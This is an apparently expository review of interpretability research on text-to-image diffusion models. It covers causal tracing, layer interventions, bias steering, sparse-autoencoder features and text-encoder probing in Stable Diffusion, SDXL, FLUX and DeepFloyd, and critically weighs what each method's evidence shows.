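Bau and colleagues followed the inserted signal through the network. The change was small at first, and later layers amplified it, more strongly near buildings than near trees or sky. They interpret this as later layers suppressing a door that doesn't suit its context. When the door was inserted in the sky, the other 492 units at that position still had values typical of sky, as did the units at all the neighbouring positions. When the researchers set every unit at a position to its average for doors, a door was much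 more likely to appear.

This is good evidence that a door depends on more than the door units, but weaker evidence that the GAN has learned a rule against doors in the sky. During training, the later layers would hardly ever have received strong door signals surrounded by sky, so they may not have learned any response to that combination. Bau and colleagues leave open how the later layers suppress the signal. Either way, a list of units labelled "door", "wall" and "sky" would not show how the network combines them.

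### Causal tracing, step by step

In a model that takes a prompt, researchers can spoil the prompt and look for components that repair the picture. This is called causal tracing, and Basu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, adapted it from research on language models. They applied it to Stable Diffusion 1.4. For the caption "a photo of an apple in a room", the procedure is:

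1. Run the model normally and save each layer's activations at every denoising step.
2. Add random noise to the input vector for "apple" and run the model again, so that the picture no longer shows an apple.
3. Repeat the corrupted run, but overwrite one layer's activations at every step with the saved ones.
4. Measure how well the new picture matches the original caption, using CLIP's similarity score.
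5. Do the same for every other layer.

The layer's effect is the difference that restoring it makes:

effect = |CLIP(restored picture, caption) − CLIP(corrupted picture, caption)|

Suppose the corrupted picture scores 0.20. If restoring one layer raises the score to 0.29 and restoring another raises it to 0.21, their effects are 0.09 and 0.01, and probably only the first layer brought the apple back. Basu, Zhao and colleagues had people judge restored pictures for ten captions per attribute and used those judgements to set the score that counts as a success.

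The researchers traced objects, styles, colours and actions using 1,344 captions. They left out the number of objects and the viewpoint because the model often gets these wrong even with a clean prompt. Tracing needs a correct picture to restore, so researchers can learn little from it about what the model can't do.

### Where Stable Diffusion's attributes turned up

Many of the U-Net's 70 layers could restore an attribute, especially those in the half that enlarges the latent. The layers that could do this differed between attributes.

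| Attribute | Example caption | A layer that restored it |
|---|---|---|
| Object | a photo of a vase in a room | a convolutional block in the second shrinking stage |
| Style | airplane in the style of Van Gogh | the first self-attention layer |
| Colour | a blue car | a feed-forward layer in the second shrinking stage |
| Action | a giraffe eating | the cross-attention layer in the middle of the network |

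The first self-attention layer restored style but none of the other three. Most cross-attention layers, which supply the usual heat maps, restored very little.

That doesn't mean the model could do without cross-attention, because restoring one cross-attention layer leaves all the others still delivering the corrupted word. The comparison may also favour the convolutional blocks. Their output normally includes the input they received, so restoring it also restores much of what earlier layers computed, whereas an attention layer's output contains only what that layer adds.

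Basu, Zhao and colleagues say these results show where the model stores knowledge. I would be more cautious, because the saved activations come from a run in which the apple was already taking shape.

By the middle of the run, the activations contain a partly formed apple. In another experiment consistent with this reading, Basu, Zhao and colleagues replaced the whole caption with noise in every cross-attention layer after the restored one, and in their examples the object still reappeared. The restored activations carried enough information about the object that the later layers didn't need the prompt. This shows where information about the apple passes during a run, but not which weights store what the model learned about apples.

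In the text encoder, only the first self-attention layer restored all four attributes, and only at the last token of the subject, such as "Gogh" in "Van Gogh".

### The pattern in other models

A year later, *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Basu, Rezaei and colleagues, 2024) repeated the tracing on newer models, including SDXL and DeepFloyd.

| Model | Text encoder | Single restoring place in the encoder | Restoring layers in the U-Net |
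|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | one CLIP encoder | yes | spread over many layers |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | one CLIP encoder | yes | spread over many layers |
| SDXL | two CLIP encoders | no | about 5% of layers |
| DeepFloyd | T5 | no | no strong ones |

They suggest that a model has a single restoring place only when one CLIP encoder is its only text encoder. This explanation fits all four models, but SDXL and DeepFloyd also differ from the older models in other ways, so the encoder may not be the reason.

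The 2023 finding was correct for the models it covered, but it doesn't necessarily apply to text-to-image models in general. It concerned the text encoder, which later developers changed. Neither Stable Diffusion 3 nor Qwen-Image relies on a single CLIP encoder, so there is little reason to expect the same location in either.

Basu, Rezaei and colleagues then tried a different intervention, LocoGen, which gives a few neighbouring cross-attention layers a different prompt from the rest. For instance, most layers might receive "a house in the style of Van Gogh" while two receive the same prompt without the artist's name. If the Van Gogh look disappears, those two layers control it.

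This worked on more models, but the locations still varied from model to model. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, two layers starting at layer 8 controlled style, and two starting at layer 6 controlled objects. In SDXL, which has 70 cross-attention layers, three layers starting at layer 45 controlled style, and five starting at layer 15 controlled objects. Five people compared pictures made with and without the change, and in about 93% of cases, they confirmed that the attribute had changed.

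In DeepFloyd, the layers that controlled who appeared in the image depended on the prompt. They started at layer 6 for "the British Monarch" and at layer 12 for "the President of the United States". So even within one model, a location found with one prompt may not hold for another of the same kind.

OpenJourney, a version of Stable Diffusion fine-tuned on pictures from the Midjourney generator, had the same locations as Stable Diffusion 1.5. Basu, Rezaei and colleagues take this as a sign that locations depend more on a model's architecture than on its training data. But fine-tuning starts from an existing model's weights, so the locations may have carried over from the original model.

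### When components back each other up

Cross-attention seemed unimportant in the 2023 tracing, which restored components, but changing the prompt in two or three cross-attention layers was enough to remove a style. These results are compatible because restoring a component and removing its information are different tests.

| Intervention | If either layer is enough | If both layers are needed |
|---|---|---|
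| Switch off A | the apple stays | the apple disappears |
| Restore only A in a corrupted run | the apple returns | the apple stays missing |

Ablation can miss a component that has a backup, as Kadem and Zheng warn, while causal tracing can miss components that work only in combination. Basu, Rezaei and colleagues found several layers in Stable Diffusion 2.1 that could each restore an object on its own, so these layers may be backups for one another. No single layer in DeepFloyd's U-Net could strongly restore an attribute, but the layers may still hold the information jointly.

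Testing components in groups would help, but the number of possible groups grows quickly with group size. A network with 70 layers has 2,415 pairs and 54,740 groups of three. LocoGen tests only adjacent layers for this reason, so it can't find two distant layers that share a function.

### Choosing a replacement

The result of an intervention also depends on what researchers replace the component's output with. Suppose a unit outputs 5 when the scene has a lamp and 4 when it doesn't. In a scene with a lamp, setting the unit to 0 changes its output by 5 and may give later layers a value that never occurred in training. If the image is ruined, that would be weak evidence about how the model represents lamps. Setting the unit to 4 removes only the difference associated with the lamp.

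Zero is therefore not a neutral value, and neither is noise. A noisy version of "apple" doesn't correspond to any other word, so some of the damage in a corrupted run may occur because the input is strange. Swapping in activations from a run with "banana", as Li and colleagues did in Qwen-Image, tests more narrowly which components distinguish an apple from a banana.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Cross-Attention Interventions*, Maliha and Hougen (2026) remove one word at a time from Stable Diffusion prompts while keeping the starting noise fixed. For each cross-attention head, they measure how each token contributes before and after the deletion, then calculate a "spike score" for how far the two distributions differ. They report that heads specialize and that their roles change over the denoising steps.

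The experiment deletes a word, so it gives causal evidence about the word. A high spike score shows that a head responds to the deletion, but not that the head is necessary for the picture. Deleting a word also moves the later words to new positions and can change their vectors in the text encoder, so a head may be responding to these side effects.

Changing a head can test whether the picture depends on it. *Patch Explorer* (2025) is an interactive tool for changing single heads at chosen layers and steps, which lets users, for example, add a unicorn's horn to a horse. In *Mechanistic Dissection of Cross-Attention Subspaces in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Bae, Jo and colleagues analyse the matrices that turn text vectors into what each head adds to the picture. They find concepts in a small number of directions within these matrices. If that is right, switching off a whole head may remove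 several concepts at once.

### Swapping gender and race in diffusion transformers

In *FAIRFLOW*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026; not the team that probed for depth) applied causal tracing to two diffusion transformers, FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3, to look for where in the models stereotypes about occupations arise. They used pairs of prompts that named the same occupation but a different gender or race.

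They generated both pictures from the same starting noise. Then they ran the first prompt again and replaced the image tokens' activations at one layer with those from the second run, during roughly the first 30% of the denoising process. The layer's score measures how close the patched picture came to the second picture:

C = 1 − LPIPS(patched picture, second picture)

The layers that stood out were 2, 18, 26 and 54 in FLUX.1-dev and 0, 1, 3, 19, 21 and 22 in Stable Diffusion 3. Chen, Zhang and colleagues call them "semantic binding hubs".

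Activations from another prompt are less strange to the model than noise, but LPIPS compares whole pictures, so a layer can score well by bringing over the second picture's background or pose without changing the person's gender. The researchers assume that little else differs between the two pictures, which is more reasonable for close-ups of faces than for full scenes. A classifier for the person's apparent gender would have tested the claim more directly.

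They also argue that early layers form the rough structure, middle layers take in the attribute from the text, and late layers spread it over the picture. The evidence is mainly attention patterns, although for the middle layers they multiplied each attention share by the size of the token's value vector, which is better than using the share alone. Layer 26 of FLUX.1-dev had a high score but little attention activity. They suspect that the feed-forward layers after it account for the score, but did not test this.

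A separate experiment on Stable Diffusion 3 shows that the forming image also changes the network's representation of the prompt. When the prompt named only an occupation, the text tokens' activations drifted towards those for the stereotyped version of the prompt. When Chen, Zhang and colleagues changed only the image tokens, the text tokens' activations moved the other way.

### An edit can work away from where a concept is stored

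Researchers often support a claim about location by editing the model at that location. Basu, Zhao and colleagues changed the weights of the one text-encoder layer that had restored all four attributes, to make "Van Gogh" produce an ordinary painting. The edit took less than a second and removed the style, while the same edit in any of the other 11 self-attention layers failed. This is good evidence that the layer matters for how the model processes the name.

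But the prompt "Starry Night painting" still produced the style. After they edited the model to replace the Eiffel Tower with the Taj Mahal, prompts about the scenery of Paris also still produced the Eiffel Tower. The edit had blocked one way of reaching the concept, but Basu, Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the U-Net still contains the concepts.

A failed edit also doesn't show that a layer has no control over an attribute. Basu, Rezaei and colleagues found layers in DeepFloyd that controlled an attribute, but their edits to those layers didn't work. They think this is because the edit changes only the subject's last token, while T5 also puts information about the subject in later tokens.

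The bias study includes a useful comparison with random layers. Chen, Zhang and colleagues learned a direction for each attribute and added it to the image tokens' activations, a technique called steering. They scored the balance of the resulting pictures from 0, when everyone belongs to one group, to 1, when all groups are equally common. With two groups, a 70–30 split scores 0.6. These are the results for Stable Diffusion 3:

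| Where they steered | Gender balance | Race balance |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 0.113 | 0.176 |
| Random layers | 0.430 | 0.506 |
| The layers found by tracing | 0.597 | 0.656 |

Steering at random layers achieved about two-thirds of the improvement. Chen, Zhang and colleagues emphasize the remaining third as support for their hubs, and it does suggest that steering works better at the traced layers. But if steering almost anywhere produces most of the effect, its success is weak evidence of where the model holds the stereotype. The pictures from random layers also matched their prompts slightly better, so the steering there may have been weaker, and stronger steering might have narrowed the gap.

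The best place for an edit can also change with the prompt. Prakash and colleagues used their DreamReader toolkit to add spectacles to people and characters drawn by SDXL-Turbo, a fast version of SDXL. They trained small edits to the cross-attention activations on about 1,000 prompts with and without spectacles. For Simba, the cartoon lion, the edit worked in the shrinking half of the U-Net. For Jack Sparrow, it worked best in the enlarging half, though the picture's CLIP agreement with its prompt fell there from 0.32 to 0.25. Two characters are too few to explain the difference, but they show that one successful edit doesn't identify where SDXL-Turbo represents spectacles.

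DreamReader can zero, scale or corrupt the same component at chosen denoising steps, so researchers could use it to check whether a localization result holds across these methods. It doesn't yet support models like FLUX, where such checks would be most useful now.

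## Sparse autoencoders: which concepts can be isolated

Units, heads and layers are parts of a network's design, and they don't necessarily correspond to single concepts. Researchers can instead look for concepts with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, and rewrites each activation as a sum of a few of them. They have found features for cartoon style, tiger fur and the buttons on a suit this way, without deciding in advance what to look for. It is less clear how much these features tell us about the model and how much they reflect the way the researchers built the dictionary.

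### Why single units mix concepts

In the middle blocks of Stable Diffusion 1 and SDXL, each image position is represented by 1,280 numbers. A model that can draw almost anything needs far more concepts than that, so there can't be one number per concept. A concept can instead correspond to a direction, which is a pattern across all the numbers. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks use such directions to store more concepts than they have numbers.

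A space can hold far more directions than it has dimensions if the directions may overlap slightly. *One-Step is Enough* (Surkov, Wendler and colleagues, 2024) cites a mathematical result that at least exp(dε²/8) directions fit in d dimensions with no two overlapping by more than ε, where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means identical. For d = 1,280 and ε = 0.3, that is about 1.8 million directions.

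Superposition causes interference, because each active concept slightly changes the readings for the others. This does little harm if only a few concepts are active at once, which seems reasonable for a small patch of a picture. A patch that shows red glazed pottery rarely also shows fur, sand and a bicycle. Superposition would also explain why one unit responds to unrelated things, since its value contributes to many directions.

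### One patch through a small dictionary

A sparse autoencoder has an encoder, which turns an activation h into a list of feature strengths s, and a decoder, which turns the strengths back into an approximate activation h′. In the version that Surkov's team used, these are

s = ReLU(TopK(W_enc(h − b) + c)),  h′ = W_dec s + b

The columns of W_dec are the features. TopK keeps the k largest strengths and sets the rest to zero, and ReLU removes any negative ones. Training adjusts the two matrices and the biases b and c to reduce the squared error

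L = ‖h − h′‖²

A smaller extra term in the loss revives dead features, which have stopped activating on any input. The training uses no labels. Because the encoder can keep only k features at a time, the dictionary needs directions that can be combined in small numbers to reconstruct many different activations.

In a simplified example, the activation for a patch of the red cup has only three numbers, (2, 2.7, 1.4), and the dictionary has four features, with k = 2. To keep the arithmetic short, the biases are zero and the encoder scores each feature by its dot product with the activation.

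| Feature | Direction | Score | Strength after TopK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cup surface | (1, 0, 0) | 2.00 | 2 |
| Red | (0, 0.8, 0.6) | 3.00 | 3 |
| Wood | (0, 0.8, −0.6) | 1.32 | 0 |
| Shadow | (0.6, 0, −0.8) | 0.08 | 0 |

The rebuilt activation is 2 × (1, 0, 0) + 3 × (0, 0.8, 0.6) = (2, 2.4, 1.8), so the squared error is 0.3² + 0.4² = 0.25.

A patch of the wooden table might have the activation (0, 2.4, −1.8), which is 3 times the wood feature. Its second number is almost as high as the cup's, so someone who studied only that unit would see it respond to both red and wooden things. The dictionary separates the two concepts by also using the third number. The table patch would also score 1.44 for shadow, even without a shadow, because the wood and shadow directions overlap. A trained encoder learns weights and biases that reduce such false readings.

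### Features in SDXL Turbo

Surkov and colleagues studied SDXL Turbo, which makes a picture in one to four steps. They switched off its eleven blocks with cross-attention layers, one at a time, and chose the four that seemed to affect the picture most. They then trained dictionaries on the change that each of these four blocks makes to the activations. For training data, they generated one-step pictures from 1.5 million captions, which gave 384 million activations per block. The main dictionaries had 5,120 features, four times the length of an activation vector.

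They then took a prompt for a film-like picture of a sloth professor in a tuxedo at a barbecue, looked at the features that were most active for it, and strengthened or weakened them one at a time.

| Block | Examples of active features | Effect of changing them |
|---|---|---|
| Shrinking half (down.2.1) | sloth professor, tuxedo, party lights | whole objects change or disappear |
| Middle (mid.0) | lower right of faces, necks, left edge of the main object | very little |
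| Enlarging half, first block (up.0.0) | suit buttons, collars, an animal's lower jaw | small local details change, for most features |
| Enlarging half, second block (up.0.1) | shadow, blue tint, animal hair | light, colour and texture change |

SDXL users already knew down.2.1 as the "composition" block and up.0.1 as the "style" block. The dictionaries show in more detail what each block contributes, and they are consistent with the finding by Basu, Rezaei and colleagues that different layers of SDXL control objects and style.

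Because a single prompt is weak evidence, the researchers also tested many features automatically. For each feature, they took ten pictures in which it was highly active and used CLIP to measure how similar the pictures were. Random pictures scored 0.57, and pictures made from the same prompt scored 0.89. Features in down.2.1 averaged 0.76 and the same block's individual neurons averaged 0.65, so the features are more specific than the neurons.

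GPT-4o wrote a label for each feature in down.2.1, such as "Eyewear: glasses and sunglasses". When a feature was switched on with an empty prompt, the agreement between the resulting picture and the label was 0.19, close to the 0.21 for pictures that had activated the feature on their own and above the 0.12 for random pictures. The labels were less reliable for predicting when a feature would be active. On average, a feature was active in at least part of the picture for 60% of pictures generated from the 100 captions closest to its label, compared with 6% for a random baseline. Poor labels may explain some of the misses, and in other cases the model may not have drawn what the caption described.

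Although the researchers trained the dictionaries on one-step generation, the dictionaries also reconstructed activations well in SDXL Turbo's four-step mode and in the standard SDXL model with 20 steps. At each step, standard SDXL runs the network once with the prompt and once without it, then amplifies the difference. A tiger-texture feature had no visible effect when the researchers added it to both runs. Adding it only to the run with the prompt worked, and the effect was strongest when they also subtracted it from the run without the prompt.

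### Moving features between pictures

To measure what the features do, Surkov and colleagues built a test called RIEBench. The model makes two pictures from the same starting noise and nearly identical prompts, such as "a cute little pig with big eyes" and the same prompt with "bunny" instead of "pig". A segmentation program outlines both animals. The researchers rank features by how much larger their share of the total activation is inside the pig than inside the bunny. They then generate the bunny again, adding the top features from the pig and subtracting those most typical of the bunny.

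A good edit makes the picture match the target prompt better (measured by CLIP) while changing the rest as little as possible (measured by LPIPS). The test has 296 pairs in nine categories, including changes of object, pose, colour, material and style. For the same amount of visible change, moving features produced a better match than moving neurons or whole activations in every category except object deletion, where the object often reappeared somewhere else in the picture.

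Even without a dictionary, adding the whole difference between the activations was very effective, and the feature edits came closer to matching its results as the researchers moved more features. The advantage of the dictionary is that it lets them move only part of the difference. Some edits moved 160 features at once, so the test doesn't show that a single feature stands for "pig".

Edits of colour, material, background and style relied mostly on features from up.0.1, and edits in the other categories relied mostly on features from up.0.0. The ranking rarely selected features from down.2.1, although those had large effects when the researchers edited pictures by hand. A likely reason is that the paired prompts and shared noise already give the two pictures a similar composition, so there is little difference to transfer.

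### What is still open at each step

In SDXL Turbo, the blocks that handle composition come before those that handle style. A model that runs for many steps can also handle the two at different steps. In *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025) studied this using Stable Diffusion 1.4 with 50 steps. They trained separate dictionaries of 5,120 features for the first, middle and last steps, in three blocks at or near the middle of the U-Net.

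The feature labels came from vision programs, not a language model. The programs named and outlined the objects in pictures generated from 40,000 captions, and a feature received an object's name if the area where it was active overlapped the object's outline with an intersection over union (IoU) above 0.5. The predicted location of a church was the set of positions whose active features had names close in meaning to "church".

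On pictures from 5,000 other captions, the masks reached an IoU of about 0.26 using only the middle block's activations from the first step. At that step the network has received only noise and the prompt, and its estimate of the finished picture shows nothing recognizable. Accuracy had almost levelled off by the middle step. These results agree with Chen and colleagues' finding, based on probes, that the layout appears early.

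An IoU of 0.26 means the prediction is rough. Tinaz and colleagues don't report how a mask covering the whole picture would score, but such a mask scored about 0.20 in Tang and colleagues' test, which used different pictures. Tinaz and colleagues' interventions are better evidence. For ten objects, including a bee, a book and a dog, they strengthened the object's features in one quarter of the picture and suppressed them elsewhere. In a separate test on 1,000 prompts, they took a feature for a cartoon look, a beach or a painting and added it at every position.

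| Stage of the edit | Object in the chosen quarter | Picture closer to the added concept | Visible change from the added concept (LPIPS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 80% | 69% | 0.653 |
| Middle | 35% | 93% | 0.385 |
| Late | 23% | 78% | 0.114 |

An object would land in the chosen quarter of the image 25% of the time by chance, so only the early edits clearly moved objects. When the researchers tried to move a large book to the top left in one middle-stage edit, the book stayed where it was and a teacup in the top left turned into a second book. Early attempts to add a style rearranged the scene without giving it the style, and late ones changed only fine texture.

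The early placement edits were ten times as strong as the middle ones, relative to the feature strengths at each position, so the comparison is not quite fair. But the middle edits already distorted the pictures, and stronger ones would probably have distorted them further without moving the objects. The 69% success rate for early style edits is weak evidence of any effect, because an edit counted as a success if the CLIP score rose at all, which might happen by chance about half the time.

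It is also unclear whether early style edits must fail. Each step had its own dictionary, so the researchers compared labels to find a counterpart to the middle step's cartoon feature in the first step's dictionary. The early edits may have failed because style isn't yet adjustable at that step, or because the chosen feature doesn't represent cartoons.

### FLUX and the effect of the dictionary

Diffusion transformers are harder to work with. *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning* (Shabalin, Kharlapenko and colleagues, 2025) studies FLUX.1 Schnell, a 12-billion-parameter model that can generate an image in one step. The researchers focused on layer 18 of the layers that process text and image with separate weights. With ordinary training, more than 99% of the features were dead, even though the dictionaries explained over 60% of the variance in the activations.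 A few directions contain most of that variance, and the surviving features were concentrated in them. Rescaling the activations before training reduced the share of dead features to under 30%.

In a test of a dictionary of 64,000 features with k = 64, Gemini 2.0 Flash described each feature from the pictures that activated it most, then judged whether the description fitted other pictures. The features mostly scored higher than individual neurons, although a few neurons scored extremely well.

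The researchers compared this dictionary with one built from the same layer of the same model using inference-time decomposition of activations (ITDA), whose directions are real activations copied from the data. The two had similar scores, but when the researchers looked through the features, they found that the sparse autoencoder's tended to be concrete things such as hats and faces, while ITDA's tended to be general properties such as colours, textures and regions.

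The concepts a dictionary isolates also depend on the pictures used. In *Revelio*, Kim, Thomas and Ghadiyaram trained dictionaries on Stable Diffusion 1.5's activations as it processed existing photographs with only a little added noise and an empty prompt. On a set of pet photographs, one layer in the enlarging half of the U-Net had features for breeds, such as Persian cats and Newfoundland dogs. The narrowest part of the U-Net had coarser features, such as animals on a blanket or dogs seen from the side. GPT-4o rated 47% of the sampled features in the enlarging layer as fine-grained, compared with 25% in the narrowest part.

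On Caltech-101, which has 101 varied kinds of object, the layers' roles changed. The narrowest part had features for elephants and sailing ships, while the enlarging layer had features for sketches and for objects on a white background. Kim and colleagues suggest that coarse shape is enough to tell an elephant from a ship, but not one breed from another. Their results therefore don't support giving a layer a fixed label such as "the breed layer". They also averaged each layer's activations over the whole picture before training, which removed information about where things were.

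### Features that change over time

Separate dictionaries for each step can't show whether a feature at step 10 continues one from step 1. *TIDE* (Huang and colleagues, 2026), a dictionary for diffusion transformers, shares its features across all steps and gives the encoder the step number. In *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models*, Yeung, Poduval and colleagues (2026) train on the whole sequence of activations at an image position, so that each feature has a time course.

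They took six snapshots from a 50-step run of Stable Diffusion 1.5. Neighbouring snapshots are very similar, and a linear formula can predict about two-thirds of the variance in each from the one before. A dictionary trained on the raw sequence would therefore use many features to describe what had merely carried over. To avoid this, Yeung and colleagues keep the first snapshot and replace each later one with its residual, the part that the formula fails to predict:

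rᵢ = aᵢ − (Wᵢ aᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ)

If information about fur enters at the third snapshot and then persists, it is present in every raw snapshot from the third on, but mainly in one residual. Of the 3,840 features trained on residuals, 64% had most of their effect at a single transition between snapshots, compared with 4% for a dictionary trained on the raw sequence.

To check the timing, the researchers switched the prompt partway through a run, for instance from a cat to a tiger, at one of four known points. They took the five features that changed most and used the time when those features normally act to estimate the switch point. The estimate was correct in 60% of 1,160 cases, compared with 25% for the raw-sequence dictionary, which is no better than chance.

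They also built their own version of a *TIDE*-style dictionary and compared its features with the residual features on DiT-XL/2, a transformer that generates pictures from class labels instead of prompts. A classifier using five features identified when the label was switched in 62% of cases with residual features and 54% with *TIDE*-style ones, where chance was 33%. This accuracy came partly from the size of the change, which depends on when the switch happens. Without that cue, the two designs performed equally well with five features.

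The evidence shows much more about when a change entered than about what the change was. The five features that revealed when the prompt was switched could not identify the kind of edit. Features in the study's examples appear to follow a grassy area or necklaces on display busts, but Yeung and colleagues say the features' meaning and causal role remain open.

### An inventory of concepts

The concepts researchers have isolated so far differ in how well they have tested them.

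| Kind of concept | Examples | Best evidence | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | bee, book, dog | early edits chose where the object appeared | Tinaz and colleagues |
| Parts | buttons, ears, beards | local edits in selected pictures | Surkov and colleagues |
| Textures and colours | tiger fur, giraffe pattern, blue tint | selected edits, and RIEBench edits of colour and material | Surkov and colleagues |
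| Styles | cartoon, painting | middle-stage edits over 1,000 prompts | Tinaz and colleagues |
| Breeds | Persian cat, Newfoundland | pictures that activate the feature most | Kim and colleagues |
| Layout | where each object will be | rough masks from the first step, and placement edits | Tinaz and colleagues |
| Relations | holding something, containment | automatic labels only | Surkov and colleagues |
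| Counts | none reported | not tested in these studies | – |
| Who has which attribute | none reported | not tested in these studies | – |

Unlike the other entries, layout has no feature of its own. The researchers infer it from where the object features are active.

The features that come closest to representing relations are in SDXL Turbo. GPT-4o labelled one "Handling or manipulating various objects", and the captions of the pictures that activate it most include one describing a man holding up a tennis ball. The feature could represent holding, but it could also respond to raised hands. The label doesn't show whether the feature distinguishes the holder from the thing held, and nobody tested this.

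The missing entries are gaps in the testing, so features for those concepts may still exist. RIEBench has no category for counts or relations. Tinaz and colleagues' labels are all names of objects, so their method could not have labelled a feature "two" or "behind".

In RIEBench's colour edits, the researchers choose which object gets the new colour. To turn a black raven white, they insert the features from a white raven inside the outline that the segmentation program drew around the bird. The result shows that features can carry colour, but not how the model, working from the prompt alone, would assign white to the raven and keep it off the tree stump. The researchers also dropped pairs in which either original picture lacked something relevant to the edit, which would exclude many of the model's own mistakes with attributes.

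### How much the dictionary leaves out or adds

The features never rebuild an activation completely. With 5,120 features and k = 10, the SDXL Turbo dictionaries explained between 59% and 74% of the variance, depending on the block. Tinaz and colleagues reported only 37% for one block of Stable Diffusion 1.4 at the last step. When Surkov and colleagues replaced the output of down.2.1 with its rebuilt version, the pictures changed by an LPIPS of 0.26, which they describe as a minor deviation.

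Both teams keep this error out of their edits by adding features to the original activation instead of the rebuilt one. The inventory of concepts may still be incomplete, since a concept could lie in the part that the dictionary failed to rebuild. Some of that part is recoverable: doubling k to 20 raised the explained variance in down.2.1 from 74% to 79%. But explained variance isn't enough to judge a dictionary by, as the FLUX dictionaries with almost no live features show.

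The number of concepts found may also partly reflect the dictionary size that researchers chose. A small dictionary might have one feature for dogs, while a larger one might split it into poodles and terriers, or into dogs' heads and dogs' legs. Surkov and colleagues compared dictionaries of 640 and 5,120 features, but only on how well they rebuilt the activations. None of these studies tracks a concept across dictionary sizes, so it is unknown how much concepts split or merge in image generators.

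Because the two FLUX dictionaries differ, it is hard to treat either one's list of features as the model's own set of concepts. A feature for tiger fur can still be a real way to control the image, even if another dictionary would divide fur and stripes differently.

Labelling the features introduces further errors. For SDXL Turbo, GPT-4o labelled each feature from 14 pictures, plus masked copies that showed where the feature was active. Tinaz and colleagues object that language models are poor at spatial reasoning and counting, sometimes report objects that aren't there, and depend on how the question is worded. Their own method uses far more pictures but can only name objects. Shabalin and colleagues worry that their automatic scores may reward features that only follow a simple property such as colour. They cite *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (Heap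 and colleagues, 2025), which raises the same concern. Training a dictionary on an image generator with random weights would show how much of a good score comes from the pictures and the labelling program.

### Feature maps are heat maps too

Surkov and colleagues also use a heat map to show where a feature is active, stretching the grid of feature strengths over the picture and colouring it from blue to red, much as others display attention. This map has two advantages over a word's attention map. A feature can be inactive across the whole picture, whereas the softmax gives every word a highest point somewhere. Features also aren't limited to the prompt's words, so a feature can mark glowing lights in the background that the prompt didn't mention.

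TopK, however, keeps features at every position, even where none fits well. Tinaz and colleagues found some features that were active only in a corner or along an edge, in pictures with nothing else in common. They suspect that these features reduce the dictionary's error when no meaningful ones are left.

A feature map can also look convincing when the feature has little effect on the picture. In the middle block of SDXL Turbo, some features marked necks or the lower right of faces, and the pictures that activated them most showed the same parts. Changing these features altered the picture only subtly. Without this test, they could not have been distinguished from the features for suit buttons, which did alter the buttons when changed.

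The intervention shows how later layers respond to a direction, but not whether the model relies on that direction when it generates a picture without intervention. Shabalin and colleagues found that an anime feature in FLUX changed the picture for the prompt "A cartoon" but not for "A person". The response therefore depends on what else is in the activations, as it did when Bau and colleagues tried to put a door in the sky. A *DifFRACT* (2026) transcoder comes closer to describing the computation because it predicts a layer's output from its input instead of rebuilding one activation.

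Weakening a feature that is already active is better evidence of use than adding one to an unrelated picture. When Surkov and colleagues did this to the sloth picture, strings of lights and party tents disappeared. The formula for the edit was

Δ′ = Δ + β · s · f

where Δ is the block's original output at a position, f is the feature and s its strength there. Setting β to −1 removes the feature's contribution. The researchers used −6, which removes it and then pushes the activation five times as far in the opposite direction. The lights might have disappeared because the model needed the feature to draw them, or because such a large push in the opposite direction suppresses lights however the model draws them. Repeating the edit with β at −1 would help to separate the two, although a faint result could also mean that other features had taken over.

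## What the text encoder settles before the picture begins

The text encoder runs before the first denoising step. If the prompt describes a zebra in a street and the encoder represents it as a zebra crossing, the image network works from that mistake whatever the starting noise.

A text vector is a long list of numbers, so researchers need some way to see what it represents. Several teams have done this by changing the text vectors and looking at the pictures the image model generates from them.

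### Stopping the encoder early

A text encoder is a stack of layers, each of which updates every token's vector. Toker, Orgad and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Lens*, take the vectors hₗ after layer l and give them to the image model as if the encoder had finished:

picture = Diff(LN(hₗ))

Here Diff is the image model and LN is the encoder's final normalization, which rescales the vectors into the form the image model takes as input. Without this normalization, the pictures were meaningless. The method needs no training.

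Toker and colleagues applied the method to Stable Diffusion 2.1, whose text encoder is a version of CLIP, and to DeepFloyd, which uses T5. They generated pictures from every fourth layer of each encoder, and human annotators or GPT-4V answered questions about the pictures, such as whether a dog was the right colour.

In DeepFloyd, single objects usually appeared between layers 4 and 16 of the text encoder's 24 layers, objects with a colour between 16 and 20, and pairs of coloured objects between 20 and 24. The model could draw "a cow" from layer 8 and "a yellow dolphin" from layer 16, but it needed the last layer for "a pink snail and an orange donut". Relations also appeared late. For "a cake on a cloud", the image from layer 8 showed a cake decorated with a cloud, the one from layer 20 showed a cake with clouds for frosting, and only the one from the last layer showed the cake on the cloud.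 Toker and colleagues describe the early layers as a "bag of concepts", in which the objects are present but have no clear relations to each other.

The choice of prompts may exaggerate this pattern. The main results include only prompts for which every picture from the last layer was correct, so accuracy there is 100% by design. A prompt with two coloured objects can also go wrong in more ways than a prompt for a cow, so random variation between layers would make it look slower to form. But selection doesn't easily explain pictures like the cloud-frosted cake, which contain both concepts but in the wrong relation.

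### Rare animals and the order of nouns

Common animals such as kangaroos appeared in DeepFloyd's pictures from about layer 8. Rare ones, such as the dik-dik (a small antelope), mostly needed the top layers. Pictures of rare animals first showed some animal, then one of the right general kind, such as a mammal, and finally the right species. Pictures of 30 celebrities showed a person early on, but the face became recognizable only in the last layers.

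CLIP behaved differently. Its first meaningful picture of a rare animal already resembled the final one, and later layers mainly refined it.

The encoders also differed in which of two nouns appeared at an earlier layer. In "a bowl of fruit", the head noun is "bowl", and "fruit" depends on it grammatically. In "a kitchen table", the head noun is "table", and "kitchen" depends on it. Toker and colleagues sampled 40 captions with the head noun first and 40 with it second. In some cases, both nouns appeared at the same layer.

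| Encoder | Position of the head noun | Head noun appeared first | Dependent noun appeared first |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | first | 50.8% | 33.9% |
| T5 | second | 51.6% | 35.5% |
| CLIP | first | 58.4% | 23.8% |
| CLIP | second | 27.9% | 54.9% |

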